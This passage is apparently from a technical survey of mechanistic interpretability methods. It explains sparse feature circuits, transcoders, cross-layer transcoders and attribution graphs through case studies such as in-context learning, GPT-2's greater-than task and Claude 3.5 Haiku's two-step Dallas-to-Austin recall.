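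Features for both readings are active on the ambiguous sentences. In layers 3 to 5 of Pythia, the average activation of each group of features is between 0.27 and 0.41, and on average more than half the features in each group are active. These averages could include sentences where only one group is active, but since both shares exceed 50%, the groups must be active together on at least some sentences. Hanna and Mueller also trained probes to predict the grammatical relation between the verb and the final noun, and the probes gave both relations a moderate probability at every layer except the last. So the model seems to represent both readings at once. Hanna and Mueller leave open whether it also represents that the readings are incompatible.

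Hanna and Mueller then asked follow-up questions about complete sentences. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the right answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no, because someone else fed the boy, but people often say yes. Pythia gave the same answer almost regardless of the question, so they used Gemma-2-2B, which answered 83% of the questions correctly for "knew" sentences and 71% for "signed" sentences.

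The circuits for the two tasks share almost no features, although they should share some if Gemma worked out its answer from its earlier reading of the sentence. The overlap, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number in either circuit, was 0% for one sentence type and 0.2% for the other. The strongest features for the questions simply promote "Yes" or "No", and many respond to phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course".

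The metric could explain part of this. It was the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No", and the correct answer was yes for half the questions. A feature that helps the model answer correctly should raise the metric on those questions and lower it on the others. If the scores are averages over both kinds, such a feature's effects would nearly cancel out, while a feature that always promotes "Yes" would keep its full score. Hanna and Mueller's intervention avoids this problem because it measures accuracy. When they turned Gemma's subject and object detectors up or down, its accuracy hardly changed. Gemma therefore makes little use of these features to answer the questions, but how it gets 83% of them right is still unexplained.

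### Tasks learned from the prompt

Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a language model will usually answer "slow", though the prompt never names the task. This is called in-context learning. Hendel et al. and Todd et al. had found that a single vector, called a task vector, can encode such a task. Averaging the residual stream at the arrows in many antonym prompts, then adding the result at the arrow in a prompt with no examples, makes the model give antonyms. This method doesn't show what the vector contains or how the model computes it.

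Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, addressed both questions in Gemma-1 2B, an 18-layer model with about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They used 23 tasks, including antonyms, capital cities, translation, verb tenses and picking an element from a list. For each layer, they trained an SAE on the residual stream, an SAE on the attention output, and a transcoder for the MLP.

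Simply passing a task vector through the SAE worked badly. It produced more than ten active features on average, most of them irrelevant, and the reconstruction had less effect on the task than the original vector. Part of the reason is that a task vector is an average over many activations, while the SAE trained on individual ones. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore treated the SAE's output as a first guess and improved it by gradient descent on

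$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

Here $\theta$ holds one weight per feature. The first term is the model's loss on the right answer when the vector built from $\theta$ is added at the arrow of a prompt without examples. The second term pushes these weights towards zero. Across several models, this procedure removed 50% to 80% of the active features without weakening the vector's effect.

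Kharlapenko and colleagues call many of the remaining features task-execution features. In ordinary text, the one for antonyms is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the word that completes the pair. In the prompts, such features are active mainly on the arrows. Adding a single one in layer 12 usually improved one task or a few related ones, such as translations into English. The chart of these results sets small effects to zero, which makes the features look somewhat more specific than they are. Subtracting the features from prompts with examples had much less specific effects, and subtracting features unrelated to any one task also did a lot of damage. An added feature can also induce a task that the model normally performs by other means, so steering alone can't identify the mechanism.

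### Adapting the search to Gemma-1 2B

Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore searched for circuits, but the original algorithm did not work on this model without changes:

- They grouped tokens by role, such as input, arrow, output and newline, and made one node for each feature in each role. Keeping every position separate would have split the same step across all the examples, while summing over all positions would have mixed steps that happen at different places in a pair.
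- They measured the loss on every pair except the first. With only the last pair, features that help with the task often got strongly negative scores at earlier pairs, and features that copy from earlier in the prompt may have been more important than those that perform the task.
- They searched only layers 10 to 17, numbered from zero. Earlier layers mostly process individual tokens, and the estimated effects there agreed less well with exact ones.
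- They ran the model without splicing in the dictionaries, the simpler route that Marks and colleagues had mentioned but not used, and did without integrated gradients.

They also used zero ablation instead of mean ablation for the faithfulness tests. With the first ten layers left intact, about 500 nodes were enough for an average faithfulness of 0.6 on held-out prompts. When they restricted the ablation to layers 11 and 12, 10 to 60 nodes were enough, because everything outside those two layers kept working.

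Breaking a task took several hundred ablations, compared with a few for agreement. Kharlapenko and colleagues often found several competing features for the same task, so others may compensate when some are missing. To test whether the circuits were specific to their tasks, they ablated the strongest nodes for one task until its faithfulness fell to 0.3, then measured the effect on the other tasks. The ablations mostly harmed the chosen task, except in related pairs, such as two translation tasks, or naming the language of a person and of a place.

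### From detecting a task to executing it

The circuits also contained features that the task vectors had not revealed. These task-detection features respond to the word that completes an example. The antonym detector, for instance, is active on the later member of a pair such as "Short Term Target" and "Long Term Target". Kharlapenko and colleagues measured how each type's total activation divides among the tokens of a prompt:

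| Token | Detection features | Execution features |
|---|---|---|
| Input ("hot") | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Arrow | 0.0% | 89.8% |
| Output ("cold") | 96.8% | 6.5% |
| Newline | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Instruction | 0.0% | 0.0% |

This suggests that the model detects the antonym pair at "cold" and that attention carries this information to the next arrow, where an execution feature activates and promotes an antonym of the new input. In Kharlapenko and colleagues' antonym circuit, a single attention feature accounts for most of this link.

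To test the link directly, they ablated the strongest detection feature for each task and measured the strongest execution feature. For most tasks, the execution feature became substantially less active. This is better evidence for a connection than there is for the agreement and garden-path circuits, whose edges are only linear estimates. The direct test is also needed here because the estimates for attention and MLP nodes became adequate only in the last third of the model, roughly where the link begins.

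The test has a limit, though. Kharlapenko and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed, so it covers the information that attention moves but not how the model decides where to attend. (Attribution graphs have the same gap.)

For two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form, the ablation had an unusually weak effect. Kharlapenko and colleagues don't explain why, but they mention that some tasks have no single detector. Instead, the dictionary has several features for particular kinds of word, including one for journalism. If professions work this way, removing one detector would leave the others to activate the execution feature. This would be feature splitting, and ablating all the profession features together would test for it. This explanation fits the "-ing" task less well, because that task does have a recognisable detector.

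Grouping tokens by role also hides any difference between the examples. The first "cold" and the tenth share a node, so the graph can't show whether the model uses early examples to interpret later ones. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) kept the examples separate in circuits for Gemma-2 2B and found that the model first adjusts its representation of each example in light of the others, then combines the task information from all of them. The first step matters most when some examples are ambiguous. Task vectors belong largely to the second step, which corresponds to the path that Kharlapenko and colleagues found.

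The same work shows that a model can do well on a task without representing the rule a person would infer. When the examples paired people with their sports, the circuit collected information about what kinds of inputs and outputs to expect, but not about which person goes with which sport. This would explain why wrong labels in the examples sometimes do little harm. It also means a feature labelled as detecting a task may only detect that the answers are sports.

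## Greater-than comparison: tracing circuits through transcoders

When an MLP layer lies between two SAE features, an edge measured on one input may not hold on another. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that, on one sentence, helps activate another feature after the MLP. The measurement doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the later feature would stay off in another sentence with a Polish surname.

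A single hidden neuron is enough to cause the problem, and GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them in each layer. Suppose a neuron's output is ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), where *a* is the activation of the surname feature and *b* that of some other feature. If *b* = 1, the output rises one for one with *a*. If *b* = 0 and *a* = 0.5, a small increase in *a* does not change the output. The edge therefore has a weight of 1 on one input and 0 on another. Averaging over many inputs gives the edge a single weight, which may be wrong for every one of them.

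### An activation times a fixed weight

Each transcoder feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector *e*, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines how active the feature is, and its decoder vector *d*, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is what the feature adds to the residual stream. Before the ReLU, feature *j* in a later layer has the value

$$u_j = e_j \cdot x + b_j$$

The stream *x* is a sum that includes the output of each earlier MLP. If a transcoder approximates one of those MLPs well, its output is about $\sum_i z_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$, where $z_i$ is the activation of feature *i*. Substituting this sum for the MLP's output gives each earlier feature its own term:

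$$\text{contribution}(i \to j) = \underbrace{z_i}_{\text{depends on the input}}\;\underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

The dot product depends only on trained weights, so a researcher can compute it without running the model on any text.

For example, suppose the later feature has the encoder vector (2, −1) and a bias of −0.3. Feature A has the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8), which gives a fixed weight of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Feature B has the decoder vector (0, 1) and a fixed weight of −1.

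| | Activation of A | Activation of B | Value before the ReLU | Later feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 | active |
| Second input | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.4 | inactive |

The weights are the same on both inputs, but A doesn't activate the later feature on the second one. The fixed weight gives A's contribution to the value before the ReLU, and whether the feature is active also depends on the other terms in the sum. A large weight may connect two features that are never relevant to the same text, so looking only at the weights can turn up connections that the model never uses.

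GPT-2 also normalises the stream before each attention and MLP layer by a factor that varies with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues measure this factor and treat it as a constant. At a given token, it scales all direct contributions to a feature equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

A token's direct effect on a feature is likewise the dot product of the token's embedding with the feature's encoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues call the list of these products for the whole vocabulary a de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Eastern European surnames, mostly Polish.

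### Paths through attention heads

A feature can also affect a later feature at another token, through an attention head. Each head has a matrix $W_{OV}$ that determines what it copies, and on each input it assigns an attention weight $\alpha_{ts}$ to the information that it moves from token *s* to token *t*. The contribution along this path is

$$\underbrace{z_i(s)\,\alpha_{ts}}_{\text{depends on the input}}\;\underbrace{(W_{OV}\, d_i)\cdot e_j}_{\text{fixed}}$$

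Suppose the head's matrix swaps the two coordinates in the example above. A's decoder vector becomes (0.8, 0.6), and its fixed weight rises from 0.4 to 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. If A has an activation of 5 at the earlier token and the attention weight is 0.7, A contributes 5 × 0.7 × 1 = 3.5. B's decoder vector becomes (1, 0), which gives it a fixed weight of 2. B therefore suppresses the later feature at its own token but promotes it through the head.

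Like Kharlapenko and colleagues, Dunefsky and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed and don't explain them.

To build a circuit, the method starts from one feature, computes the contributions of all earlier features and heads to it, keeps the largest few, and repeats this from each of those. It then merges the resulting paths into a graph, counting each shared segment only once.

### How GPT-2 picks a later year

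Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, had already traced this behaviour to particular attention heads and MLP layers. They scored the model by the probability of valid end years minus the probability of invalid ones:

$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

where *YY* is the last two digits of the start year. The full model averaged 0.817 on 10,000 prompts. In their circuit, attention heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, where MLPs 8 to 11 (the last four, counting from zero) raise the probability of later years. When only the circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received a year ending in 01, the score was still 0.727.

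Dunefsky and colleagues traced the same behaviour with transcoders. On a single prompt, the strongest paths ran through features in MLP 10, which got their input through head 1 of layer 9. This head was also in the earlier circuit.

They then ran all 100 prompts, for the years 1700 to 1799, and picked out the MLP 10 features whose activations varied most. Tracing these features back through the head led to first-layer features whose de-embeddings had two-digit numbers at the top. Tracing through the fixed weights alone, without a prompt, also led to two-digit numbers. This is unlikely to be chance, since only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

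To see how the features affect the output, they multiplied each feature's decoder vector by the matrix that produces the logits. Of the features they plotted, the three whose activations vary most each respond to a range of start years, raising the logits of years after that range and lowering those of years before it. GPT-2 may therefore approximate "greater than" with several overlapping ranges, without comparing two numbers directly. But Hanna and colleagues also found a sharp cutoff between the year just before the start year and the year just after it, which broad ranges would tend to blur. Such blurring would hardly change the main score, because it counts all valid years together.

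Dunefsky and colleagues also compared the features with MLP 10's hidden neurons. They took the 100 features and 100 neurons whose activations varied most, zero-ablated all but the top *k* of each, and measured the score. With fewer than 24 units kept, the features did better. A handful of features recovered most of the performance, while reaching the same level took many more neurons. The full transcoder did not quite match the original MLP.

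Adding the 24th feature made the score drop sharply. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest this happened because the feature raises the logits of all years about equally. That can't be the whole explanation, because they computed the probabilities over two-digit numbers only, so an exactly equal boost would cancel out. The drop must come from small differences between the boosts or from the feature's effects on the last layer and the final normalisation.

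The episode also shows that variance is a poor way to choose units, because a feature can vary a lot without helping with the task. Ranking the neurons by their effect on the score might have given them a better result. (The later dispute over neurons is partly about how to choose them.)

### Guessing what a feature does without reading the text

If the fixed weights describe how the model works, a researcher should be able to infer what a feature responds to without seeing the texts that activate it. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on nine randomly chosen features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They allowed themselves to use weights, de-embeddings and circuits from strongly activating texts, but not to look at the tokens. In seven of the nine cases, they also did not allow themselves to check which first-layer features were active, because those features often reveal the words.

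In one of the two easier cases, the circuit led from the target feature to semicolon features at the current token and to features for years, surnames and an opening parenthesis at earlier tokens. The researchers guessed that the target feature responds to semicolons in academic citations, as in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the texts confirmed it.

The researchers graded five of their nine guesses as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. One success was a guess that the feature was largely uninterpretable but sometimes responded to Cyrillic text. In one failure, they guessed "biology" for a feature that responds to scientific subjects in general. In the other, many attention heads contributed, and the researchers settled on phrases such as "with a total estimated", which covered only some of the activating texts.

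The case studies also show how the transcoders depart from the model. One feature responds to "caught", mainly as a participle. In the original model, its activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". With transcoders in place of all the earlier MLPs, the values were 16.45 and 9.00, a much weaker distinction. On one citation, the semicolon feature's activation fell from 12.5 to 4.9. Small errors in each layer evidently add up. A researcher can avoid some of this error by recording activations in the original model, but a circuit can't explain a distinction that the transcoders fail to reproduce.

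### The same task with a cross-layer transcoder

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire revisits the year task using a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to the MLP outputs of several layers. Goodfire trained the transcoder on GPT-2 small with 49,152 features per layer, twice as many as Dunefsky and colleagues used. The company then made an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", selected the 16 features with the largest effects on each of the ten highest logits, and measured what these features did for other start years.

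The graph shows the same broad route, from the start year to the end of the sentence, where features in the later layers promote particular years. Several respond just before larger numbers in ordinary text. But the individual features are less tidy than in the earlier studies:

- The strongest one for the answer "18" promotes years above 12, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the start year. It can promote 62 after 1790.
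- Another is active only for start years from 06 to 14 and promotes years from about 10 to 30.
- A third is active only for 11 and promotes numbers close to 11.
- One promotes *small* numbers after small start years, which works against the task.
- Others follow number patterns. One promotes even years after odd start years and, in ordinary text, is active on the "and" in "pros and cons".

Sparsity could explain the narrow features. A dictionary can represent the response to 1711 with several broad features that many start years share, or with one specialised feature. Using one specialised feature keeps fewer features active, and a wide dictionary has room for many specialised features. The result would look like a lookup table even if the model uses overlapping ranges. This would be feature splitting within a computation, which would simplify the graph for each prompt but hide what the prompts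 have in common.

How the researchers chose features could also account for much of the difference. Dunefsky and colleagues selected features that varied across start years, so a feature that ignores the start year could not have ranked highly. Goodfire selected features that mattered for 1711, which would explain why some work only near 11. Its graph also explains the high logit for "20", so it can include features that have nothing to do with the comparison, such as one for even numbers. Goodfire acknowledges that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. It picked the examples by hand and reports no ablations, so the study shows which features the dictionary has for this task but not how much GPT-2's answers depend on them.

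### Do transcoders cost anything?

An SAE takes as input the same output it must reconstruct, whereas a transcoder doesn't, so one might expect the transcoder's fixed weights to come with a larger error.

Dunefsky and colleagues found no such drawback in three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. With the same number of active features, replacing an MLP's output with a transcoder's harmed the model's predictions no more than replacing it with an SAE's reconstruction, and sometimes less. But they tuned the learning rate on transcoders, which may have disadvantaged the SAEs. In a blind reading of 50 features of each kind, they could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

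Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, got a more mixed result. They also tested skip transcoders, which add a linear map of the input to the output. The table shows how much each dictionary increased the model's prediction loss, in percent:

| Model and number of active features | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
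| Pythia-160M, 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | 1.50 | not reported | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 32 | 1.60 | not reported | 0.53 |

The plain transcoder did worse than the SAE both times. It also did worse with 64 active features than with 32, which is odd enough to suggest a problem in training. But its features were easier to interpret, scoring 85.4% on an automated test of whether written explanations fit the features, compared with 74.6% for the SAE with 32 active features.

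Skip transcoders had the smallest loss in every row. In principle, they also keep the factorisation, because a linear map only adds another fixed term to the weight between two features. But whatever passes through the linear map has no features to interpret. Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to work well for circuits but did not test this.

The cleanest comparison comes from *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which trained transcoders and SAEs for FLUX.1, a diffusion model that generates an image by removing noise in steps. FLUX.1 processes text and image in separate streams, and *DifFRACT* tested three layers of each. The two kinds of dictionary had identical architectures and training, except that the transcoders received the MLP's input and the SAEs received its output. At equal sparsity, the transcoders' reconstruction error was equal or modestly lower in all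 six configurations, but this measure does not show how much the errors matter to the final image.

Mazur and colleagues also tested whether the connections between features are useful in practice. FLUX.1 often draws a white stop sign red. Suppressing the model's "red" feature produced the requested colour in 56.2% of images, across eight prompts for objects in unusual colours. They then suppressed three more features, choosing them either from a transcoder graph or by how often they were active alongside the "red" feature. The second method needs no graph, so it would also work with an SAE.

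| How they chose the three extra features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Active together with "red" | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour was not statistically significant, so the graph's main advantage was that it damaged fewer objects. On two other image models, where a vision-language model judged the results, the graph features also did better on colour, by 19 and 24 percentage points. Three of the eight prompts came from an earlier experiment in which the same graph features had already worked well, which may bias the results somewhat in the graph's favour.

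## Two-step factual recall: attribution graphs through cross-layer transcoders

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Two different internal processes could produce this answer. The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, as a person probably would. Or Dallas and Austin might have appeared together so often in its training data that it gets from one to the other without the intermediate step of identifying Texas.

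Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the Texas step inside Haiku. They used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. It extends the transcoder circuits of Dunefsky and colleagues, in which a feature's contribution to a later feature is its activation times a fixed weight. The method produces an attribution graph, which shows how features, input tokens and reconstruction errors add up to the model's output on one prompt.

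### One feature for several layers

Per-layer transcoders, which each replace a single MLP layer, tend to produce long chains of nearly identical features. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so information from an early layer becomes relatively weak unless later layers write it again. With per-layer transcoders, each repeated write needs its own feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

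A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) allows one feature to do all of this writing. The feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of each later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of the features in layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU sets a number to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. On the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT replaced the whole chain with features in layer 1. (This makes the graph easier to read, but it can also skip steps that the original model takes.)

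All layers of the CLT train together, on the loss

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where λ and *c* are constants that the researchers choose, and $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert$ is the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. The function tanh levels off at 1, so once a feature is clearly active, making it stronger adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty therefore limits how many features are active more than how strong they are.

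Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 30 million features for Haiku and up to 10 million for an 18-layer research model. In the research model, the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. In Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active. The Dallas graph comes from the Haiku CLT, the less accurate of the two.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) take a lot of compute to train because each feature has so many decoder vectors. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for Gemma-2-2B, and that training one with 5 million features would take about 3,800 hours for Gemma-2-9B.

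### From a replacement model to an exact copy

The replacement model uses the CLT's reconstructions in place of all the MLP outputs, while its attention layers work as usual. Small errors in each layer add up, as they do with Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders.

The replacement model with the largest CLT produced the same top token as the research model on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the research model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text would probably be higher. Researchers still cannot count on the replacement model to give the original's answer on a difficult prompt.

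Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt they study:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations, its attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and the factors by which it normalises the residual stream.
2. Compute the CLT's feature activations from the recorded residual stream.
3. At every layer and token, subtract the CLT's reconstruction from the true MLP output, and store the difference as an error vector.
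4. Rebuild the computation from the features and the error vectors, with the attention patterns and normalisation factors frozen at their recorded values.

The local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on this prompt.

### Computing the edges

The graph has a node for each input token, each active feature at each token, each layer's error vector at each token, and each of the likeliest output tokens. As in Dunefsky and colleagues' circuits, a feature's value before the threshold, $h_t$, splits into one term for each earlier node. In the local replacement model the split is exact, because the error vectors supply whatever the features miss and everything travels through fixed linear maps:

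$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}, \qquad A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}$$

The sum on the right covers the layers that feature *s* writes to before feature *t* reads. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ combines all the linear paths from layer $\ell$, where *s* writes, to the point where *t* reads. These paths run along the residual stream and through attention heads with frozen attention weights. For a token or error node, the node's own vector replaces the activation and decoder vectors.

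A backward pass adds up all these routes without listing them, which would take far too long. The program places the target feature's encoder vector at the target's layer and token, then propagates it backwards through the original model. Stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation factors leave only the linear routes. The gradient must not go through the MLPs because the features already account for the MLPs' effects. At each earlier place, one dot product per source gives that source's edge to the target. A single pass yields every edge into one target, so the compute needed for the whole graph grows in proportion to the number of active features.

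With invented numbers, and only one error node, a very small Dallas graph could look like this:

| Target | Incoming edges | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | token "Dallas" +1.75, error +0.75 | 2.5 |
| "Say a capital" feature | token "capital" +1.6, error +0.4 | 2.0 |
| "Austin" logit | "Texas" +5, "say a capital" +2, token "Dallas" +2, error −1 | 8.0 |

The edge from "Dallas" straight to the logit is a shortcut that avoids Texas.

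### Exact for the copy, a hypothesis about the model

In the local replacement model, this table also predicts the effect of a change. Halving the input from "Dallas" lowers the "Texas" feature from 2.5 to 1.625. Each unit of the "Texas" feature adds 2 to the logit, so the logit falls by 1.75 through that feature and by another 1 through the shortcut. The prediction is exact as long as no feature crosses its threshold, because the thresholds are the only nonlinear part left.

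The original model may respond differently. Its MLPs would recompute their outputs with thousands of hidden neurons instead of a few features. Its attention heads might attend to other tokens, and its normalisation factors would change. The errors, which the copy holds fixed, would probably change too.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges farther away. I think the comparison is slightly generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches the function's slope as well as its value, while the error vectors guarantee only the value. Even with a dictionary of random directions, the local replacement model would reproduce Haiku's answer on the Dallas prompt exactly, because the error vectors would make up the difference. The attribution graph's edges would still be exact for the local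 replacement model, but they would explain nothing about Haiku.

### Reading and testing the Dallas graph

A graph can still have hundreds of nodes after pruning, so Lindsey and colleagues grouped features with similar roles into supernodes. In their simplified graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit for "Austin". A shortcut operates alongside this two-step route.

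The researchers chose the feature labels and groups before testing them in the original model. To suppress a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. To swap Texas for California, they took California features from a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", then activated them on the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features.

Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, shows similar tests on a Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B:

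| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Haiku | Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Haiku | Suppress "say a capital" | The answer is no longer a capital |
| Haiku | Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |
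| Gemma-2-2B | Suppress "capital" | Texas |
| Gemma-2-2B | Suppress "Texas" | Albany |
| Gemma-2-2B | Add "California" | Sacramento |

The swap is the best evidence for the Texas step because it changed the answer to the one that the two-step route predicts, whereas almost any damage to a model can make it lose the right answer. The California features might have promoted "Sacramento" directly, without using the "capital" part of the prompt. The other tests make that less likely, since suppressing "say a capital" stops Haiku from naming capitals. Lindsey and colleagues also tried other swaps, which needed stronger injections for some features that did not represent a US state.

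The tests don't show how much of the normal answer depends on the Texas step. In the small graph above, setting the "Texas" feature to zero lowers the "Austin" logit from 8 to 3. Setting it to −2.5 lowers the logit to −2, because the feature now subtracts from the logit and can outweigh the shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues report that they often needed negative values to change the output meaningfully, and they suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. So the Texas step exists and can control the answer, but without intervention the shortcut might account for much of it.

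The Dallas prompt is also one of the successes that Lindsey and colleagues chose to report. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How well the edges predict interventions

Changing a CLT feature can count part of its effect twice because the feature writes to many layers. Suppose a "Texas" feature writes to layers 5 and 8. In the original model, the layer 8 MLP may produce Texas-related output partly in response to layer 5's output. Adding the feature's decoder vectors at both layers during a run would then duplicate some of the effect at layer 8.

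Ameisen and colleagues instead compute the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and hold them fixed, so the model recomputes its MLPs only after that range. They call this constrained patching. Within the range, the change can spread only through the fixed linear routes. The direct effects therefore match the graph automatically, and only the indirect effects and the final output test the graph.

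On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the change in later features. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. Some of that agreement is automatic, since each intervention covered three layers. The measure also ignores signs, so the score would not drop if a feature that the graph shows as a promoter were actually a suppressor. Another test compared predictors of how much ablating a feature changes the output. The feature's total influence through the graph was a better predictor than its activation or its direct edge to the output.

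A stricter test makes the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compares all the later activations. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew considerably over later layers. The test froze attention patterns in both models, so it left out one likely source of disagreement. Larger dictionaries also seemed to do slightly worse, although they reconstruct activations better.

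This is hard to reconcile with how well the Dallas tests worked. Part of the explanation may be that those tests are much easier to pass. They change whole groups of features, often by large amounts, and check only whether other groups go up or down. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. The graph seems to show reliably which groups of features affect which others, but not the size of each edge.

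### Compared with sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues' circuits for subject–verb agreement also have features and error nodes, but the two methods answer different questions:

| | Sparse feature circuit | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | SAEs for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream | Transcoders for the MLPs only |
| What the graph explains | A metric that the researcher defines | The logits of the likeliest next tokens |
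| Contrastive input | Needed for patching, but not for zero ablation | Not needed |
| Prompts | A dataset, with averaged scores | One |
| Edges | Estimated effects on the metric in the original model | Exact contributions in the local replacement model |
| Error nodes | Can have incoming edges | Have no incoming edges |

An attribution graph doesn't need a contrastive input, so it can include any active feature that contributes to the output. The agreement circuit for "The girls that the assistants hate", by contrast, had no nodes at "assistants", because that word was the same in both sentences of each pair. Working without a contrastive input makes the graph more complete but less focused. When the research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", part of the graph consists of features that promote sports in general, including football. These features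 help explain why "basketball" has a high logit, but not why its logit is higher than that of "football".

Using a single prompt also limits the conclusion. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode that replicated the method, call attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model gets from Dallas to Austin on one prompt, but it doesn't directly show how the model stores state capitals.

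Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, cite more accurate edges as a reason to prefer transcoder circuits to SAE circuits. A transcoder edge gives the exact size of an effect in the local replacement model, whereas an SAE edge roughly estimates an effect in the original model. Which edge better describes the original model depends on how closely the replacement model imitates it, and the perturbation tests show that it does so only roughly.

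### The replacement score and the graph completeness score

An error node in an attribution graph has no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one stops there. The multi-lab group found that graphs often have too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important circuits. In one such case, Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware, using scrambled spelling and capitals in the request, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

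Two scores measure how much of a graph has this problem. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out the formulas for a graph with one output token *o*. They begin by taking the absolute value of every edge and scaling the edges into each node so that they add up to 1:

$$\hat{A}_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}, \qquad B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

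The strength of a path is the product of its scaled edges, and $B_{t,s}$ adds up the strengths of all paths from *s* to *t*. Every path traced back from the output ends at either an input token or an error node. The replacement score is the share that ends at the set *E* of input tokens:

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e \in E} B_{o,e}$$

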